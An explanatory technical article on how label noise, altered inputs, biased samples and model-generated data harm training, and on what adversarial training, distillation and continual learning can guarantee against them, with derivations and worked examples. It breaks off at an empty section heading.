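# Adversarial training, distillation and continual learning as defences against noisy or model-generated training data

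## The kinds of damaged training data and the three training methods

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training uses examples to set these values. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog". A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. Language models train in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the label. The procedure doesn't check whether the examples are right, so if the data contains errors, lowering the loss can mean fitting the errors more closely.

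Training data has always contained errors, and a growing share of it now comes from other models. Researchers have proposed defences that include adversarial training, knowledge distillation and continual learning (also called lifelong learning). All three predate the spread of machine-written text, and whether one helps depends a good deal on what is wrong with the data.

### Four kinds of damage

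The most familiar kind is label noise, or wrong labels, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other with equal probability. Asymmetric noise makes some mistakes more likely than others, so a dog is mislabelled as a cat more often than as a fish. Instance-dependent noise also depends on the individual picture, so a blurred photograph of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. It is the most realistic of the three and, at the time of the survey, was the least studied. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise a whole training set, including its wrong labels, and then do badly on new examples.

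An altered input is the reverse case, in which the label is right but the input has changed. For example, the same photograph of a dog might be correctly labelled but have every pixel slightly too light or too dark. A person wouldn't notice the difference, but it may affect a model's output. Such changes can be accidental, like sensor noise in a camera or the garbled characters that a decoding error leaves in text from the web. They can also be deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong.

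A biased sample can misrepresent the world even when every example in it is correct. Some groups may be too rare. If a set of 10,000 faces includes only 100 people with dark skin, a model that fails on all 100 can still score 99% overall. A group may also appear mostly alongside a misleading cue. If nearly every cow in a set of animal photographs stands on grass, a model can score well by recognising grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach.

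Generated data, also called synthetic data, consists of examples that a model produced. Suppose that one human sentence in 10,000 uses a certain regional idiom, and that a language model has learned exactly that frequency. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them contains the idiom is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A second model that trains only on those sentences will most likely have no example of the idiom to learn from, even if each sentence is flawless. Rare cases like this make up the tail of a distribution. Actual generators are less faithful and thin the tail further, because people often run them at settings that favour the most likely words.

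### Random errors and systematic errors

The four kinds look different, but whether their errors are random or systematic matters more for a defence. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines both types of error for labels. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and has no particular direction. Systematic error is consistent, as when a language model gives higher scores than human annotators would or keeps misclassifying the same topics.

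Random errors partly cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. With 100 added, an image of a 7 is labelled "7" about 11 times in 101, and as each of the wrong digits about 10 times. The random labels' effects on the parameters roughly cancel, which leaves a small but consistent push towards the right answer. Their best network still classified more than 90% of clean test images correctly.

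To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The errors cancelled out only while the correct label remained the most common one for its class, by at least a small margin.

Random damage to text seems to do even less harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed random gibberish into the training text of a small language model. With 20% gibberish, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Loss is an incomplete measure of harm, though. For one noisy model with a comparatively low loss, accuracy on later classification tasks still fell by about 1.5%. Their explanation for the small rise in loss is that gibberish and real text have no contexts in common, so what the model learns from gibberish barely affects its predictions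 for real sentences. If that is right, generated text should be much more harmful than gibberish, because it shares nearly all its contexts with human text.

The error rate of a dataset is a poor guide to the harm it will do, because systematic errors do not cancel out, however many examples there are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained a strong model on several sets of labels that had the same share of mistakes but in different patterns. When the mistakes fell at random, the model often kept improving throughout training and did not learn them. When the mistakes came from a weaker model, the strong model often improved for a while and then began to reproduce them. When the mistakes were on the longest inputs, a very simple pattern, it learned them much faster.

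A generator's errors are mostly systematic, and different generators tend to share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models on a public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched one third of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error, but faulty keys can hardly explain all of it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that failed a question. Shared errors also make voting less effective as a remedy. In that paper, fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best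 single model scored 90.5%.

Voting fails there because systematic errors repeat. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a work on errors in datasets extracted from scientific papers, explains that independent sources outvote a random error, but a systematic error can become the majority. No purely statistical test can then tell it from the truth, so finding it takes outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where each value came from.

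Omissions are even harder to detect. A person can catch a wrong label by looking at the photograph and seeing a dog, but an inspector could read all 1,000 sentences in the example above without finding anything to correct. They would notice the missing idiom only by comparing the sentences with human text.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training came out of computer security. Researchers had found that they could make an image classifier fail with changes too small for a person to see, and they wanted models that would withstand such attacks after deployment. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard objective:

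minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its label, L for the loss, δ for a change to the input, and S for the set of allowed changes. S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the unchanged examples, while adversarial training lowers it on the version of each example within the budget that has the highest loss.

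Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual procedure approximates it by projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
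4. Put back inside the budget any pixel that has left it. If a pixel began at 0.50 and ε is 0.10, a step that takes it to 0.63 ends at 0.60.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the model's parameters on the altered image with its original label.

The search can miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that methods of this type will rarely find a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that one could exist at isolated points.

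Adversarial training keeps the label y fixed during the search, so if a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the model is trained to predict "cat" throughout the neighbourhood of that image. The search also stays within ε of examples already in the dataset, so it offers no obvious way to recover cases that a generator left out.

### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small model to match the combined predictions of a large group of models, called an ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A smaller student model learns to match the outputs of a large teacher model that is accurate but too slow or expensive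 to serve to many users.

The student learns more from a teacher than from ordinary labels, which name only one answer, because the teacher supplies soft labels, which give a probability for every possible answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model will almost never mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot.

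Often the informative probabilities are tiny. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, figures too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the raw score for answer i and q_i its probability. At T = 20, the weights of the 2, the 3 and the 7 go from 1, 0.000001 and 0.000000001 to roughly 1, 0.50 and 0.35 (before rescaling so that all the answers sum to one). The student can now see that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

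The student usually trains on the given labels as well. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, write the combined objective for each example as

ξ · loss(teacher's soft label, student's prediction) + (1 − ξ) · loss(given label, student's prediction)

The weight ξ is the imitation parameter. At ξ = 0 the teacher plays no part, and at ξ = 1 the student ignores the given labels. Suppose the teacher assigns the dog labelled "cat" a probability of 70% for dog and 30% for cat. With the standard classification loss and ξ = 0.8, the student in effect trains towards 56% dog and 44% cat, so the correct class has the higher probability. The hope is that distillation can remedy label noise in this way, but that depends entirely on the teacher being right where the label is wrong. In self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture,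 the teacher has usually learned from the same noisy labels.

Although distillation is considered here as a defence against generated data, it also involves training on a model's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, cite it as evidence that models can train successfully on labels that are all generated. In the classic set-up, though, only the labels come from a model, while the photographs are real.

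### Continual learning

Continual learning aims to train a model on data that arrives in sequence without losing what the model learned earlier. When a neural network learns one task and then trains only on another, the updates move its parameters away from the values that worked for the first task, and its performance on that task drops fast. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and others had guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are mixed together. Large language models have the same problem, according to *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025).

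Replay, the most widely used remedy, restores the mixture. The developer keeps some earlier examples in store and adds their loss to the loss on the new data:

total loss = loss on current data + loss on replayed data

When storage is limited or privacy rules forbid keeping old examples, generative replay uses a model to produce stand-ins for them. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that good generators are hard to train, especially step by step or on complex data. They also point out that an earlier version of the network often labels the stand-ins, which makes the procedure a form of distillation. Generative replay also deliberately creates a small loop of training on generated data.

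Another approach keeps no old data and penalises changes to important parameters:

total loss = loss on current data + ½ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i after the previous task, and F_i estimates how much the previous task depends on it. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, and compared the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for larger F_i. Estimating F_i well is difficult because a network's behaviour depends on its parameters in complicated ways. A related method penalises changes in the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, rather than changes in its parameters, often with the same loss as in distillation.

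A developer can also add capacity by giving each new task its own parameters and leaving the old ones unchanged. *Learn it or Leave it* (2024) classifies such methods as parameter isolation. Many of them require a label at test time showing which task an input belongs to, and scraped text is not sorted into tasks.

All these techniques protect what the model learned earlier, whether or not it was true. They suit a case where the early data was sound and the later data is doubtful, but they would preserve mistakes learned from bad early data. Van de Ven and colleagues list noise tolerance among the features that practical continual learning still requires, and note that researchers usually train on cleaned datasets.

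### Model collapse and the proposed remedies

Model collapse is, roughly, the loss of accuracy or variety when successive models train on the output of earlier ones, but definitions differ. Wu and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Others define collapse as shrinking variety, or as error that grows without limit. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the term more loosely for performance that degrades as more generated data enters training over time. They report both that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that mixed training is safe below a cap that depends on the task. These findings are compatible only if the studies behind them used different definitions of collapse or different conditions.

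The effect of generated data also depends on whether developers keep the old data. Suppose they start with 1,000 human documents and each generation of models writes 1,000 more. Under replacement, they discard the old documents each time, so the second model trains only on generated text. Under accumulation, they keep everything. After four rounds, the collection still has all 1,000 human documents along with 4,000 generated ones, a contamination ratio (the generated share) of 80%.

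Collapse resembles catastrophic forgetting in that a model loses something an earlier model had. Xie and Hu distinguish the two by cause. In forgetting, new tasks interfere with old ones, while in collapse the training data has drifted because models generated it. Replaying old examples could plausibly help with both, provided the old examples are real.

Their August 2026 review draws countermeasures from earlier studies, and these mostly concern the data: keeping some human data in every round, capping the generated share, avoiding generator settings that cut off rare cases, and recording where each example came from. It adds some changes to training, such as giving rare examples more weight. It also suggests how much generated data is tolerable, from 60–90% for low-risk creative work down to 10% or less for medical, legal or financial reasoning, but it cites no experiment for these figures.

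Xie and Hu describe continual learning early in their review as background, but suggest it and adversarial training as possible remedies for collapse only in the closing section, among directions for future research. They write that adversarial training "may help" to preserve robustness and that continual calibration against trusted data "could slow collapse". They also suggest borrowing episodic memory, which is close to replay, from continual learning. They report no test of any of these against collapse. They do not list distillation as a remedy, and discuss it mainly as a way for a teacher's unwanted traits to reach a student.

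### What theory, experiment and observation can establish

A proof shows what must happen at any scale and for any number of generations, but only if its assumptions hold. In their analysis of linear regression, Das and Sanghavi assume that label errors average zero and are independent of the inputs and of one another. These assumptions are reasonable for typing errors, but a language model's errors violate them because they cluster on certain topics and recur from one model to the next.

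Experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, as in the comparison of label sets with equal error rates. Their weakness is that their conditions differ from those in practice. Ru and colleagues used a model of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and made their gibberish with a random number generator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommends listing the ways a set-up differs from the situation it stands for and checking whether the result holds when the set-up changes.

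Deployed models provide evidence at full scale, with the data developers actually use. But developers change a model's data, architecture and size together, seldom train a comparison model without the generated data, and often don't disclose the composition of the data. A successful model trained on a large share of generated data refutes the claim that such data always ruins a model, but it doesn't show which of the developers' choices prevented the damage.

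## Theory: what adversarial training can guarantee

Adversarial training has a proven guarantee against one kind of damage, in which someone slightly alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies such tampering, which it calls delusive attacks. Ordinary data cleaning does little against these attacks, because an expert who rechecks the labels finds no errors, and if the attacker has altered every example, discarding the altered ones leaves nothing to train on.

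### The theorem

The result concerns risk, which is a model's average loss over a distribution of examples rather than over one training set. Ordinary risk uses the original inputs, and it equals the error rate if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Adversarial risk is the average loss when each input is replaced by the version within the budget ε that gives the highest loss.

Tao and colleagues measure the damage with the infinity-Wasserstein distance. To calculate it, each original example is paired with a damaged one so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible. That largest distance is the infinity-Wasserstein distance. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) defines it in the same way. Tao and colleagues also treat two examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. If an attacker changes no pixel by more than 0.03 and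 leaves the labels alone, the distance is at most 0.03, because each photograph can be paired with its own altered copy.

Write D for the original distribution and D̂ for the damaged one. The theorem is:

if the distance between D and D̂ is at most ε, then for every classifier f, ordinary risk of f on D ≤ adversarial risk of f on D̂

The proof compares each original photograph x with its damaged partner x̂, which has the same label and lies at most ε away. The adversarial loss at x̂ is the highest loss at any point within ε of x̂. Since x is one of those points, its loss cannot be higher. Averaging over all the pairs gives the theorem. A model with an adversarial error of 15% on the damaged data will therefore misclassify at most 15% of the originals, even though the developer has never seen them.

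The bound holds for any classifier and any measure of distance between inputs, but it guarantees less in practice. Projected gradient descent only approximates the worst case, so a developer may underestimate the adversarial risk. Low adversarial risk on the training set also doesn't ensure low risk on the underlying distribution. Finally, the analysis doesn't account for the order of the training examples. An attacker could exploit that order when it is meaningful, as in continual learning, and Tao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

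The developer also has to guess ε. If the guess is too small, an original photograph may lie outside the neighbourhood of its damaged partner, and the inequality can fail. If it is too large, the inequality still holds but may be of little use, because the model has to withstand changes that nobody made. Once ε exceeds half the distance between a dog picture and a cat picture, some images lie in both neighbourhoods, and no model can give them both labels. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one set of experiments by Tao and colleagues, the best values of ε were all smaller than the attacker's.

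### A worked example

Tao and colleagues also analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones, all with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise:

strong feature: average y, standard deviation σ

each weak feature: average ηy, standard deviation σ, with η below 1/3

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the sign of the strong feature matches the label 84.1% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches it only 50.4% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 is as reliable as the strong feature. The best classifier for clean data gives the strong feature weight 1 and each weak feature weight 0.01, and is right 92.1% of the time.

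Now an attacker with a budget of 2η shifts every weak feature by 0.02 towards the wrong class, so its average for the positive class goes from +0.01 to −0.01. The same budget could only reduce the strong feature's average from 1 to 0.98. Ordinary training on the altered data gives the weak features negative weights. On the original data, the weak features then exactly cancel the strong feature, and accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. With 30,000 weak features, accuracy would be about 16%.

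Adversarial training with the same budget avoids this. Suppose the model gives a weak feature a negative weight, which fits the altered data. The inner search can add 0.02 to the feature in the positive class, which raises its average to +0.01, so the negative weight now favours the wrong class. If the weight is positive, the search subtracts 0.02 instead, which does even more harm. The best weight is therefore zero. The strong feature keeps its weight because no change within the budget can reverse its average. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature. Its adversarial error on the altered data is 16.4%, which is the theorem's bound, and its error on the original data is 15.9%.

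That is a large recovery, though still eight points short of what clean data would have allowed. Adversarial training would lose the same eight points on clean data, because the same budget would produce the same classifier. A shift of 0.02 can reverse a true average of +0.01 as easily as a false one. In this model, adversarial training drops every feature weak enough for the budget to reverse, whether or not it is corrupt.

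An attacker can also exaggerate the weak features, raising their average from η to 3η. A classifier trained in the ordinary way then relies on them too much, and its accuracy on the original data is 89.7%. Here the worst change within the budget happens to undo the attack by bringing the averages back to η. The robust classifier therefore has weights of 0.98 and 0.01, almost the same as the original ones, and its accuracy is 92.1%. For both attacks, the analysis of adversarial training covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features.

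### Which damage falls outside the guarantee

The theorem requires the original data to lie within ε of the damaged data, so we can check the other kinds of damage against that condition. Tao and colleagues do not make the following argument, which is a deduction from the theorem.

The guarantee fails for wrong labels, because a dog photograph labelled "cat" is infinitely far from the correctly labelled original. The distance can be finite if equally many cats are mislabelled "dog", because each mislabelled dog can then be paired with a real cat from the original data. But each pair is as far apart as a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, and a model trained with so large a perturbation budget could hardly tell the two classes apart.

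If a class vanishes, the distance is also infinite, because the lost horses can't be matched to any example labelled "horse". Strictly, any change in class proportions, even from 10% to 9%, also makes the distance infinite, though a developer who knows the true proportions can correct for that change by reweighting.

If an image generator instead stops producing Chihuahuas but still produces other dogs, the distance is finite because the label "dog" still occurs. Every lost Chihuahua must pair with some other dog, so the distance is at least the gap between a Chihuahua and the most similar remaining dog. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, about 3% of each pixel's range. Photographs of two different dogs will almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel.

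The ∞-Wasserstein distance can be large even if the generator only makes Chihuahuas rarer. If they fall from 2% to 1% of the dogs, half of them must pair with other breeds, and the distance depends only on the longest move, however few examples make it. Other Wasserstein distances average over all the moves. In the 1-Wasserstein distance, for example, moving 1% of the data over a distance of 5 adds only 0.05. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes a proof that the ∞-Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the averaging ones. It can stay small when the proportions change only if the breeds shade into one another. Each picture can then pair with a slightly different neighbour, and a long chain of short moves shifts the proportions, which is impossible between clearly separate groups.

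For language models the conclusion is simpler, because the label is the next word. If a generator never uses a regional idiom, the idiom's words become rarer as labels, and the original text is then infinitely far from the generated text, however one measures the similarity of the preceding text. No budget can therefore extend the guarantee to rare text that the generator has dropped. Adversarial training might still help with generated data for other reasons, but this theorem gives no grounds to expect it.

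Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, point out a related gap in methods that protect against every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the data. These methods handle small movements of data points, but a few arbitrary outliers can greatly distort the distance. Nietert and colleagues enlarge the set of distributions to allow both small movements everywhere and arbitrary corruption of a fixed fraction of the data.

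The guarantee can cover one kind of bias, a misleading cue in a known place. Tao and colleagues used images with a handwritten digit in one half and a car or truck in the other, where the digit alone was always enough to determine the label. Earlier researchers had failed with adversarial training on these images using a uniform budget. Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the vehicle, and the model learned to recognise vehicles. To do the same for the cows on grass, a developer would have to know that the grass was the problem and which pixels showed it.

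### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training also introduces label noise of its own. The inner search changes the input but keeps the label, and Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the label then fits less well. Suppose a photograph is unmistakably a dog, but after the change people would call it a dog only 90% of the time. A training set that labels every such photograph "dog" has in effect 10% label noise. Even a small distortion matters because it affects every example.

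They prove a lower bound on this noise. For perturbations computed from the true label probabilities, and with a probability that the developer can set as high as desired,

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(m/L) − (ε²/4)M − sampling term

Here q is the data quality, the average probability that the given label is right for its input. L limits how steeply the true label probabilities change near an example, m and M describe how sharply they curve, and the sampling term shrinks as the dataset grows. For small budgets the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise rises with ε and falls as the data gets cleaner. If the images are completely unambiguous (q = 1), the guaranteed noise is zero. For larger budgets the second term dominates and the bound becomes uninformative.

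The argument assumes that the original labels contain no errors. Dong and colleagues support it with an experiment in which they adversarially altered a training set once, then trained a network on the fixed set in the ordinary way. At a large enough budget, the network's test error fell and then rose again. Random Gaussian noise caused no such rise, even at a much larger radius. The difference seems to be that adversarial changes push an image towards another class.

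This would help explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dong and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the decline. Robust overfitting is stronger with larger budgets, which is consistent with the formula. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same pattern.

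If ill-fitting labels cause robust accuracy to fall after its peak, better labels should reduce the fall. Dong and colleagues achieved this by combining adversarial training with self-distillation from an adversarially trained teacher, choosing the temperature and the weight on the teacher's soft labels automatically. Robust accuracy peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, so the method removed nearly all of the decline.

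Later work emphasises the limits of the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest training images of CIFAR-10 separately. Robust test accuracy began to drop just when the network began to fit the hard images, while its accuracy on the easy ones stayed the same. They conclude that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorising their labels. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for training images that all 60 robustly trained models of a given architecture got wrong, each at its best point in training. There were 8,979 such images for a small architecture and 1,559 for a large one. Since the larger networks could learn most of the images that the small ones got wrong, bad labels can't be the only cause. The accounts are still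 compatible. In each, the network memorises labels late in training that it can't derive from any robust feature, and softer labels reduce the pressure to do so.

Robust overfitting also weakens the theorem's guarantee in practice. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust error can be low on training data but high on test data, and that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, robust accuracy was 47%, so the theorem guaranteed only that clean error was at most 53%. The actual clean error was about 17%.

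### Groups in place of neighbourhoods

Adversarial training is one case of a broader idea called distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

minimise over θ: the maximum over distributions Q in the set of [ average loss under Q ]

If the set contains every distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the data, this is adversarial training. For biased data, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a set that contains every possible mixture of known groups. The average loss of a mixture can't exceed that of its worst group, so the objective becomes

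minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of [ average loss on group g ]

This objective reduces the error on the worst group, which is 100% for the face model that scores 99% overall but fails on everyone with dark skin. Changes in group frequencies can break the guarantee of adversarial training, but they are harmless here as long as the examples within each group remain representative.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one over land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. The group objective raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, and to 86.0% when they also stopped training early. They also tested it on a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and blond men were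 rare. There, the group objective alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Adding early stopping raised it to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

The reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so training has almost nothing left to reduce. Early stopping, or a strong penalty on large parameters, prevents the perfect fit, so training has to trade one group's loss against another's. Small groups remain harder to learn. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest.

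The method also requires a group label for every training example, so someone must know the relevant groups in advance. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population with two or more groups contains at least one whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training already solves the method's problem for the shortened list, so the method may bring no gain, or some solution to that problem serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. They stress that this may not apply to every omitted group. They add that in medicine, vulnerable groups are often identified only after deployment.

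*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines the two ideas by taking the worst case over groups and over small shifts within each group. This suits a group with few or slightly distorted examples, but not one that a generator has dropped entirely, because a group's average loss cannot be computed from a dataset that contains none of its members.

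## Theory: when learning from a model's own predictions removes noise

The guarantee for adversarial training does not cover wrong labels. Distillation can change the labels, but in self-distillation the teacher has usually learned from the same noisy labels, so it isn't obvious how the student could be more accurate than the teacher. Das and Sanghavi explain how this can happen, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

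### Less variance, more bias

The model is ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise

½ Σ_i (y_i − ⟨θ, x_i⟩)² + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Here x_i is an input, y_i its label, ⟨θ, x_i⟩ the weighted sum and ‖θ‖² the sum of the squared weights. The penalty λ pulls the weights towards zero, which keeps the model from fitting all the random error in the labels. Each label is the true value plus noise, y_i = ⟨θ*, x_i⟩ + η_i, where θ* denotes the true weights. The noise η_i has mean zero and variance γ², and is independent of the inputs and of the noise on other examples.

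The teacher fits these labels. The student then uses the same λ to fit targets that give weight ξ to the teacher's prediction and 1 − ξ to the given label. At ξ = 0 the student is identical to the teacher. For other values, its expected squared error in the weights has two parts. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many draws of the noise, and variance is the error that comes from the particular draw. Both are sums over the directions in which the training inputs vary:

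squared bias = Σ_j a_j · (c_j / (1 + c_j))² · (1 + ξ / (1 + c_j))²

variance = (γ²/λ) · Σ_j c_j / (1 + c_j)² · (1 − ξ c_j / (1 + c_j))²

The symbol a_j is the squared size of the true signal along direction j, and c_j = λ/σ_j², where σ_j measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. The penalty shrinks a direction more when c_j is large. (The squared bias also has a fixed term for directions in which the inputs do not vary at all, where no method can recover the signal.)

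As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the variance falls and the bias grows. The teacher has already shrunk both the signal and the noise in the labels, and the student shrinks them again. The second shrinkage lowers the total error if the labels contain enough noise.

With a single direction and with a, c and λ all equal to 1, the total error is

¼ (1 + ξ/2)² + (γ²/4) (1 − ξ/2)²

and the best weight is ξ = 2(γ² − 1)/(γ² + 1). At a noise variance of 3, the best weight is 1, so the student should ignore the given labels, and its error is 0.75 against the teacher's 1. At a noise variance of 9, the teacher's error is 2.5. A student that ignores the labels has an error of 1.125, but the best weight is 1.6, which lowers the error to 0.9.

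### Learning against the given labels

A weight of 1.6 on the teacher leaves −0.6 for the given label. If the label is 5 and the teacher predicts 3, the student's target is 1.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.8, which is further from the label than the teacher's prediction is. This makes sense when noise dominates, because the gap between label and prediction is then mostly noise. The prediction still contains some of the same noise, so moving further from the label removes more of it.

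Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. They prove that the best weight always rises with the noise variance and exceeds 1 once the noise is large enough. Practitioners usually search only between 0 and 1, so they would miss a best weight above 1. Weights above 1 also worked best on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted.

Part of the benefit comes from correcting a badly chosen penalty. In the example with a noise variance of 9, raising λ from 1 to 9 and training once also gives an error of 0.9, because with one direction only the amount of shrinkage matters. With several directions, λ sets the shrinkage of all of them together, and ξ gives the developer a second control. Das and Sanghavi derive a condition under which the best self-distilled model beats the best ridge model. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) extends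 this to repeated rounds. If s directions stand out from a uniform background, s rounds of self-distillation achieve the best performance of any method that rescales directions.

### Averaging the labels of similar examples

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) shows that self-distillation in classification in effect averages labels among examples with similar features. A model that gives similar predictions for similar images can't fully fit one wrong label among them, so its prediction for each image blends that image's label with the labels of similar images.

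Suppose that in a group of similar dog photographs, 60% are labelled "dog" and 40% are mislabelled "cat", and that each training run, including the teacher's, moves every label halfway towards the group average. The label of a mislabelled photograph then goes from 0% dog to 30% after the first run, 45% after the second and 52.5% after the third, at which point "dog" is the leading answer for every photograph in the group. Jeong and Chung calculate how many rounds are needed for perfect accuracy and how much label noise the method can tolerate.

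Further rounds eventually do harm, because dogs and cats also resemble each other somewhat. Each round mixes the labels of the two classes a little more, until all the pictures have nearly the same blend of both labels.

When many labels are wrong, a single round can outperform many if the developer first keeps only the teacher's top two answers for each picture and gives each 50%. If the wrong labels are scattered over many classes, "dog" is one of the two answers for nearly every picture of a dog, while the other answer varies, so the next round of averaging favours "dog". The proofs assume fixed features, equal class sizes and a similarity between pictures that depends only on their true classes. They also replace the function that produces the probabilities with a linear approximation.

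In this account, noise removal is the main benefit, whereas Hinton and colleagues emphasised the extra information in soft labels. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) compare the two explanations in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. Their data are two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, with some labels flipped at random. They train a linear classifier and choose the best settings for each round of self-distillation.

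With no flipped labels, there is no label noise to remove, so any gain has to come from the soft labels. In that case, the error rate fell by less than 0.4 percentage points. The gains were larger with flipped labels, and hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the teacher's leading answer, did about as well as soft ones. Rounding a 60% probability of "dog" up to 100% removes the remaining noise from that label, provided "dog" is the right answer.

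The gain from several rounds was largest for medium-sized datasets, and too many rounds again reduced accuracy. Learning from pseudo-labels alone became difficult when one class was much rarer than the other. Takanami and colleagues obtained these results with the replica method from statistical physics, whose predictions agree well with their simulations but have not yet been rigorously proven.

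### Repeated rounds on fresh inputs

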